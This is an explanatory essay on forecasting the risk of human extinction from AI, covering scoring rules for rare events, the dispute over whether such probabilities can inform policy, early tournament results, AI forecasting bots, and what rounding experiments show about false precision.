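The logarithmic score can be used to work out how many such questions a fair test needs. Two forecasters can be compared by multiplying together the probabilities each gave to everything that happened. If one forecaster's product is 20 times the other's, the results favour that forecaster by 20 to 1. Logarithms turn the products into sums, so 20 to 1 is a lead of ln 20, or about 3.0, in total logarithmic score.

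Suppose that events of this kind really happen 1% of the time. The forecaster who says 1% then gains an average lead per question of

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.0141

and needs about 213 independent questions to lead by 3.0. If the events really happen 0.1% of the time, the forecaster who says 0.1% gains an average of

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.01) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 0.0067

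and needs about 445. This takes longer because the evidence consists almost entirely of nothing happening, and each uneventful question shifts the odds by less than 1%.

These are averages, and luck can easily upset them. The table shows what 213 questions could reveal if the true rate is 1%.

| Events in 213 questions | Chance of this | Odds in favour of the forecaster who said 1% |
|---|---|---|
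| 0 | 12% | 1 to 7 |
| 1 | 25% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 27% | 15 to 1 |
| 3 or more | 36% | at least 150 to 1 |

The better forecaster has only about a one-in-three chance of reaching 20 to 1 after exactly 213 questions, and a 12% chance of looking clearly worse.

The number of questions needed to show that one forecast is better than another grows in inverse proportion to the probabilities. The superforecasters' median forecast for human extinction caused by AI by 2030 was one in a million. If that was correct, showing that it was better than a forecast of one in 100,000 would take nearly 450,000 questions.

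The tournament's figures for 2100, 3% from the experts and 0.38% from the superforecasters, are easier to tell apart in principle. A test would take about 83 questions if the experts are right and 160 if the superforecasters are, but there is only one question. If AI hasn't caused extinction by 2100, the result will favour the superforecasters by 0.9962/0.97, or 1.03 to 1. Someone who had trusted both groups equally should then give the superforecasters a 50.7% chance of having been right. Extinction by 2100 would be much stronger evidence for the experts' figure.

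### Too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should not base decisions on such estimates. They held that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and they found no justification for these estimates that a sceptic would have to accept.

Narayanan and Kapoor saw no useful reference class for human extinction by AI, comparable to the records of similar drivers that an insurer can use to justify a probability. Past animal extinctions, for example, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A tested theory can sometimes replace such records. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones.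 Nobody has a comparable theory of AI development and government.

The estimates therefore rest on the forecasters' judgement, and in the tournament they varied widely. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written explanations and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as AI cooling the planet to make computers run faster. They thought a good record in forecasting elections was no more reason to trust someone's forecasts of AI extinction than their forecasts of an alien landing.

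They also argued that scoring rules barely penalize exaggerated probabilities for rare events. They imagined a perfect forecaster and a second who gives the same forecasts but never a probability below 1%. By their calculation, showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

The figure of 100 million questions assumes, oddly, that the two forecasters answer different questions, so most of the noise comes from one of them happening to get harder ones. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only where the true chance is below 1%. On those questions, the cautious forecaster trails the perfect one by about 0.0025 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. After 1,000 of them, the perfect forecaster leads by about 2.5, with a standard deviation of about 1.6, and so has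 roughly a 95% chance of being ahead. In the imagined mix of events, getting 1,000 such questions takes about 100,000 questions in total, a thousandth of the original figure.

Large exaggerations are even easier to detect. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events that really have a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none will happen, and the results will favour one in a million over 1% by about 20 to 1. Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore wrong to say that a habit of overestimating rare events can't be detected. But they were right about AI, the case that matters to them, because a forecaster can be sensible about 300 ordinary rare events and still be badly wrong about AI.

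Narayanan and Kapoor also argued, less convincingly, that an unsure forecaster would do best to report the high end of a range, because the logarithmic score penalizes a forecast of zero infinitely if the event happens. But someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 0.505%. That average is the person's overall probability, so reporting it does not inflate the estimate. They concede in a footnote that the rule rewards the average.

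### In defence of the numbers

In the same interview, Karger accepted that both groups might be wrong and that researchers don't yet know how to elicit very low probabilities. He argued that the numbers were worth publishing because politicians already act on unstated beliefs about these risks, and disagreement is harder to discuss without figures. Someone who reads 0.38% and 3% can at least say which is closer and explain what the others have missed. He compared the estimates to surveys of expected inflation, which economists have used since the 1960s to track changes in opinion.

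The follow-up with the 22 people supports him. "AI is dangerous" and "AI is not dangerous" would have hidden the fact that both sides expected very powerful AI this century and mostly disagreed about when the danger would come. (The interview also shows how easily these figures go astray. Karger at one point gave 6% and 1% as the tournament's medians for AI extinction, but they are the medians for extinction from all causes.)

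Molly Hickman, who had worked on the tournament and later joined Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (Hickman, 2024). Hickman pointed out that they were making forecasts too, since they wrote that restricting AI would probably increase the risk and recommended policies that suit "a range of possible estimates". Hickman asked how much restrictions would increase the risk and what range of estimates they meant. A reader of their essay similarly argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse.

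To show how numbers clarify a disagreement, Hickman imagined someone who gives AI extinction one chance in a million and a major AI-enabled cyberattack a 1% chance. After such an attack, this person would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand, a thousandfold increase that Hickman mistakenly calls tenfold. The beliefs are also inconsistent, because a 1% chance of an attack that would raise the estimate to one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the person's original total. Even a professional can make mistakes with numbers this small, but a reader could not have found these if Hickman had written "extremely unlikely" and "somewhat more likely".

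Narayanan and Kapoor have the better argument about what a government can do with the medians, since a minister could not defend an expensive law by citing a 3% risk if the law would be a mistake at 0.38%. But the medians are still worth publishing, as Karger and Hickman argue. If a policy is justified even at 0.38%, the disagreement between the groups doesn't affect the decision, and nobody can know that without an estimate from each group.

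### The first questions to resolve

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Three of the four AI questions asked forecasters to predict scores on the standard language-model tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

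| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions. Multiplying the ratios in each row gives odds of about 65 to 1 in their favour. Four questions can produce odds this high because surprises are far more informative than another uneventful year. But that figure assumes the questions are independent, and they aren't, because better language models raised all the scores together. If the four results amount to one piece of evidence of average strength, the odds are only about 3 to 1.

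The experts had no such advantage overall. On questions in their own fields, they were almost exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts may have expected faster progress from technology in general, which would have helped them on AI and hurt them on climate.

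Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that existing trends would continue. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but even the median didn't beat the rule that trends would continue.

Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, and the most accurate quarter was not noticeably more or less worried than the least accurate. These results therefore did not show whose estimates for 2100 to trust.

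Some superforecasters thought extinction unlikely partly because they expected advanced AI to come late, but the AI results so far show that superforecasters have underestimated the pace of progress. That is a reason to move their 0.38% estimate towards the 1% they gave assuming AGI by 2070. The underestimate is hardly any evidence about the 1% itself, which depends on what AI would do once it existed. Another test comes in 2030, with the resolution of a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom agrees that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does agree, the superforecasters' logarithmic score will be 4.6 and the experts' a much better 2.4.

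### Forecasts that waited 25 years

The closest thing to a test over decades comes from political forecasts collected in 1988 and 1997 by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who also helped run the tournament. The forecasters estimated the chance that particular countries would become declared nuclear powers or have their borders changed within 5, 10 and 25 years. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, compared these forecasts with what had happened by 2022.

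Experts forecast nuclear weapons more accurately than other forecasters did, with an average Brier score of 0.034 over all three periods against 0.057. Over 10 and 25 years, the experts also clearly beat a rule that predicted no change and a rule that gave every country the correct average frequency, known only in hindsight. Forecasts of border changes were worse, at 0.097 for experts and 0.092 for everyone else, and their errors grew about two and a half times as fast with the length of the forecast period. Even so, both groups did slightly better than the hindsight rule.

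This is encouraging evidence that forecasts beyond a few years can be useful, but only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they answered quickly. Tetlock and colleagues had also chosen subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance, and technology can change much faster.

The study also provides no evidence about how accurately people forecast very small probabilities. Forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and round anything below about 5% down to zero, so 3%, 0.38% and one in a million would all have been recorded as zero. The events weren't especially rare either, as 12% of the nuclear forecasts and 23% of the border forecasts came true over 25 years. In 1997 Tetlock also asked for the chance of nuclear war within a hundred years, but those answers can't be scored until 2097.

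### AI systems as forecasters

AI may soon make part of this problem easier, because AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on short-term questions. In the four quarters up to mid-2025, Metaculus found that its professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 11, 9, 18 and 20 points per question, with no sign of the bots catching up. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the professionals also won every later comparison up to mid-2026, but by then their lead had almost gone. Ben Wilson (December 2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that they led by only 0.26 points per question in the summer comparison that ended in a statistical tie. Wilson also reports a similarly small lead in the spring, when Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions.

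Other comparisons mostly agree. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* judged people and AI to be equally good at forecasting, after a Metaculus contest in which people took the first two places and an AI came third. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches the same conclusion more cautiously, based on the institute's own test.

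Some of that test's questions, however, come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by August none of the 527 forecasters in the test had reliably beaten that price, and 442 had done worse. An AI could therefore score very well by copying the market. The superforecasters' median didn't reliably beat the price either, so this casts more doubt on how much skill the test can measure than on whether people and AI perform equally well.

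An AI doesn't get tired or bored, so it can build a record that no person has by answering thousands of questions about bank failures, floods or coups that each have around a 1% chance in the coming year. It could easily answer the 213 or 445 questions that would take a person months, and researchers could find out fairly quickly whether the events it gives a 1% chance happen 1% of the time or 0.1%.

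A good record of forecasting floods still wouldn't show that the same AI was right about extinction. Reciprocal scoring wouldn't help much either, because an AI that has read the tournament's results can predict that superforecasters will say about 0.38% without thinking about the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor expected human forecasters to start from the published medians too.

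## An experiment on rounding forecasts and what it says about false precision

The superforecasters' figure of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100 looks more exact than anyone's knowledge of the subject. Critics call this false precision, meaning that a number is more precise than the evidence or method behind it can support. The usual remedy is to round the number or use words instead, but words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but they told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were favourable.

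*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts this episode and measures how much accuracy forecasts lose when rounded.

### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers answered 380 yes-or-no questions on world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They answered in percentages. Friedman and colleagues replaced each percentage with the midpoint of a broader category and calculated how much the Brier score rose (lower scores are better). They used four scales:

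- **Two categories.** Intelligence reports often say only "we judge" that something is true, which means little more than "probably".
- **Three categories.** These correspond to low, moderate and high confidence.
- **Seven equal categories.** These run from "remote" to "almost certain". Everything from 0% to 14% becomes about 7%.
- **Seven unequal categories.** US intelligence agencies adopted these in 2015. The categories at the ends are narrower, so "remote" stops at 5%.

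| Average increase in Brier score | Seven unequal | Seven equal | Three | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 6% | 15% |
| All forecasters | 0.7% | 1.9% | 12% | 31% |
| Trained people in teams | 0.8% | 3.3% | 18% | 49% |
| Superforecasters | 6% | 40% | 236% | 562% |

Rounding hurt the best forecasters' accuracy the most. On the median question, superforecasters' scores worsened by 10% with seven equal categories and by 142% with two. These percentages exaggerate the loss. For example, a forecast of 2% for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004, and rounding it to 7% makes the score about twelve times as large, but the new score of 0.005 is still excellent.

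For most people, seven well-chosen categories are nearly as good as percentages, but using only two or three loses a lot of information. People made finer distinctions after an hour of training, and also when they worked in a team. After adjusting for forecasting accuracy, Friedman and colleagues found that education and skill with numbers made no clear difference.

### Why a loss shows that the digits meant something

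Suppose a forecaster gives a 3% chance to each of 100 events, and three of them happen. The average Brier score is

0.03 × 0.97² + 0.97 × 0.03² = 0.0291

Rounding every forecast from 3% to 10% raises the Brier score from 0.0291 to 0.0340, which is 17% worse. If ten of the 100 events had happened instead of three, rounding would have improved the score from 0.0949 to 0.0900. The original 3% forecast scores better as long as fewer than 6.5% of the events happen.

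This example moves every forecast in the same direction, so it mainly tests whether 3% was too low. Adding another 100 events with a forecast of 17%, which also rounds to 10%, would test whether the forecaster can make fine distinctions. If three events happen in the 3% group and 17 in the 17% group, rounding erases a real difference and worsens the score by 0.0049 per forecast. If ten happen in each group, the forecaster couldn't tell the groups apart, and rounding improves the score by the same amount.

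Friedman and colleagues also tried rounding to the average forecast in each category instead of the midpoint. Their findings held, so the losses don't come only from shifting forecasts towards the middle.

### Very small probabilities and longer waits

The effect of rounding forecasts near 0% and 100% depended heavily on the forecaster's skill. Rounding forecasts below about 14% to the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal categories made superforecasters' scores 32% worse on the median question. For forecasters as a whole, the same rounding improved the median score by 0.5%, or by 7.5% under the logarithmic rule. Many forecasters were too confident, and 19% of all forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%.

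Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. The published results support this for superforecasters but not for the typical forecaster.

The losses also shrank as the wait grew longer. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), an earlier draft based on 288 questions, separates forecasts by the number of days left before the question closed:

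| Median increase in Brier score | Seven equal | Three | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters, under 29 days | 2.6% | 12% | 42% |
| All forecasters, over 83 days | 0.7% | 3.3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, under 29 days | 41% | 312% | 757% |
| Superforecasters, over 83 days | 5.6% | 21% | 63% |

The shorter group leaves out the easiest forecasts, those of 5% or less in the last two weeks. The draft describes its findings as generally robust across time horizons, and superforecasters still lost accuracy on the longer questions. But their loss with seven categories was about a seventh as large as on the shorter ones, and the 0.7% loss for all forecasters was too small to distinguish from zero.

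### Why this does not support "0.38% by 2100"

Forecasters in the published study made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. Nobody knows how much of the remaining benefit would persist in forecasts made 78 years ahead.

The forecasts were also much less precise than a figure like 0.38%. About half were multiples of ten percentage points, and another quarter were other multiples of five. The average superforecaster could use about eleven categories, each about nine percentage points wide, before extra detail stopped making a statistically detectable difference in accuracy. More questions would probably reveal finer skill, but hardly enough to justify giving forecasts to hundredths of a percentage point.

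The digits in 0.38% may not reflect anyone's judgement. The median of 88 answers is the average of the middle two, so middle answers of 0.25% and 0.5% would give 0.375%, which rounds to 0.38%. By the method used earlier to compare 1% with 0.1%, showing that 0.38% was better than 0.4% would take nearly 590,000 independent questions.

Precise numbers can also mislead readers, who may take "12.4%" as a sign that someone measured carefully. The rounding experiment tested only accuracy, so it provides no evidence about this.

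Extra digits don't help a badly calibrated forecaster either. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 quick judgements by nearly 2,000 national security officials, most of them about current facts. When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they gave it 10%, it was true 32% of the time. Answering 50% every time they said 10% would have improved their Brier score for that group from about 0.27 to 0.25. Officials who answered in words showed similar biases, so vague language doesn't prevent overconfidence. Two minutes of training significantly reduced it.

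### Testing long-range forecasts the same way

Researchers could apply the same test to forecasts whose dates have passed, though Open Philanthropy found that many of these are too vague to score. The best candidates are probably the 25-year political forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues studied. Those answers were given in steps of ten percentage points, and rounding them to seven, three and two categories would show whether even such coarse steps carried information.

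New forecasts would allow a better test, though Open Philanthropy points out that each experiment would take ten years or more to produce results. Organisers could publish the rounding categories in advance, ask the same people about events one, two, five, ten and 25 years away, and measure how quickly the loss of accuracy from rounding shrinks as the forecasts look further ahead. If the loss reached zero at ten years, there would be no reason to trust the exact digits in a fifty-year forecast.

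With forecasts of 3% and 17%, as in the example above, the test needs about 280 independent questions for the average loss to be twice its standard error, but questions about AI are rarely independent.

For small probabilities, researchers should use the logarithmic score and categories that differ by a constant factor, such as 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. A comment on LessWrong's *Precision of sets of forecasts* suggests adding random noise to the log-odds instead of rounding. For example, researchers could randomly double or halve the odds, which turns 1% into about 2% or 0.5%. If this doesn't make the scores worse, any distinctions the forecasters made that were finer than a factor of two were probably worthless.

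### What the alternatives to a single number cost

The $5 billion programme described at the start would prevent a $1 trillion loss, so it breaks even at a probability of 0.5%. This example shows what a decision-maker gains and loses by using something other than a single number.

A range is easy to read and is often enough. If the range is 1–3%, the programme is worth the money anywhere within it, but a range of 0.1–1% doesn't settle whether the programme is worth funding. A range also needs an explanation, because it could show how much experts disagree or how much one person's estimate might change. A range of 0–100% is never wrong, but it gives the reader no information.

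A full distribution shows how likely each value is. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%. The average is 2.55%, and only the average matters for an immediate decision. But the distribution also shows that research to find out which figure is right would be worth up to $2 billion, because half the time it would avoid a programme that loses $4 billion on average. The drawback is that the forecaster must supply many more numbers, so the shape of the curve can itself be falsely precise. The effort is usually worthwhile for arrival dates, where the timing matters.

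**A set of probabilities** includes several acceptable values without ranking them by likelihood. This avoids inventing a distribution, but the decision then needs an additional rule. If the set contains every value from 0.1% to 1%, a planner who guards against the worst expected loss pays $5 billion to avoid an expected loss of $10 billion, while one who acts only if every value favours acting does nothing. The choice of rule can therefore matter as much as the choice of a single probability.

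**Scenarios** describe possible futures without giving their probabilities. One popular method asks people for extreme but "plausible" outcomes, in the hope that this will stretch their thinking further than asking for "probable" ones. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) tested this with scenarios about coronavirus and the housing market in Britain. People asked for extreme but plausible values gave much the same answers as people asked for extreme but probable ones. People asked for "surprising" values gave more extreme answers.

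The experiment measured how extreme the answers were, not whether they were accurate or useful. Scenarios are best for finding possibilities that a forecaster has missed, such as the events that could speed up AI but were left out of the 0.4% estimate. To decide whether preventing a disaster is worth $5 billion, somebody still has to judge how likely each scenario is.

### Does deep uncertainty rule out a number?

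Some critics think that people know too little about certain events to give any probability. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote of such matters, "We simply do not know." The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought probabilities had no real value without a large amount of reliable data. Derbyshire and colleagues add that giving a probability directs attention to what people know and away from the gaps in their knowledge, where surprises come from. A low probability based on weak knowledge could therefore lead people to ignore a disaster they should have prepared for.

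One reply is that every event, even a coin toss, is unique in some way, so uniqueness alone can't rule out a probability. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that whether an event is unique depends on the choice of reference class. They are right, but choosing a reference class is much harder for transformative AI than for a coin toss.

A better reply is that decisions already imply probabilities. Friedman and colleagues argue that anyone who supports a high-stakes decision must believe that success is likely enough for the expected benefits to exceed the costs. Someone who rejects the $5 billion programme purely on cost is acting as if the risk is below 0.5%. If the same person then pays $20 billion for another programme that would prevent the same loss, they are acting as if the risk is above 2%, a contradiction that stating a probability would have exposed.

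This reply shows less than its supporters sometimes suggest. Rejecting the programme implies only that the risk is below 0.5%, which could mean 0.4% or 0.0004%. People may also decide for reasons that don't depend on expected value, such as a legal duty or a government's need to justify its policies to sceptics. So deep uncertainty is a good reason to give fewer digits and a wider range, but not to withhold an estimate, since it is often enough to know which side of a threshold the probability is on.

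### How many digits to report

Forecasters should keep all the digits while calculating and round only the final answer. Rounding the ten steps of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate to the nearest ten percentage points (with 95% becoming 100%) raises the product from 0.40% to 0.57%. Rounded coefficients caused a much larger error in the fusion review's printed formula, which gives a date for the first plant that is ten years in the past.

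How far to round a probability depends on its size. *CTSpedia's Avoiding Insufficient or Excessive Precision* recommends rounding only if all the values that round to the same figure are roughly equivalent. By that test, whole percentages are fine for 37% but too coarse for small probabilities, since "1%" could mean anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, a threefold range.

For probabilities below a few per cent, long-range forecasts can usually support no more precision than an order of magnitude. But rounding to the nearest power of ten can hide too much, because it turns both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% into 1%. A scale of 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10% keeps them apart without suggesting that anyone can tell 0.38% from 0.4%. *AIS terminology proposal* (Egg Syntax, 2024) recommends that AI safety researchers adopt standard terms for probability ranges. Writers should print the numbers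 beside the words to avoid a misunderstanding like Kennedy's.

Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, objects to any rounding. Lewis wants forecasters to state their exact best guess and how much they expect it to change with, for example, another hour of thought. This is good advice when the number will go into another calculation. In a headline about 2100, rounding 0.38% to 0.4% loses nothing measurable, and how much the forecaster expects the estimate to change is more useful than the extra digit.

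A forecaster could write "about 0.4%, and a fresh estimate next month would probably fall between 0.1% and 1%". The best way to find that range is to estimate again a month later without looking at the old answer, noting any important news in between. If the two answers differ by a factor of three and no news explains it, the second digit of either is meaningless. Even if the answers agree, the forecaster may have made the same mistake twice.
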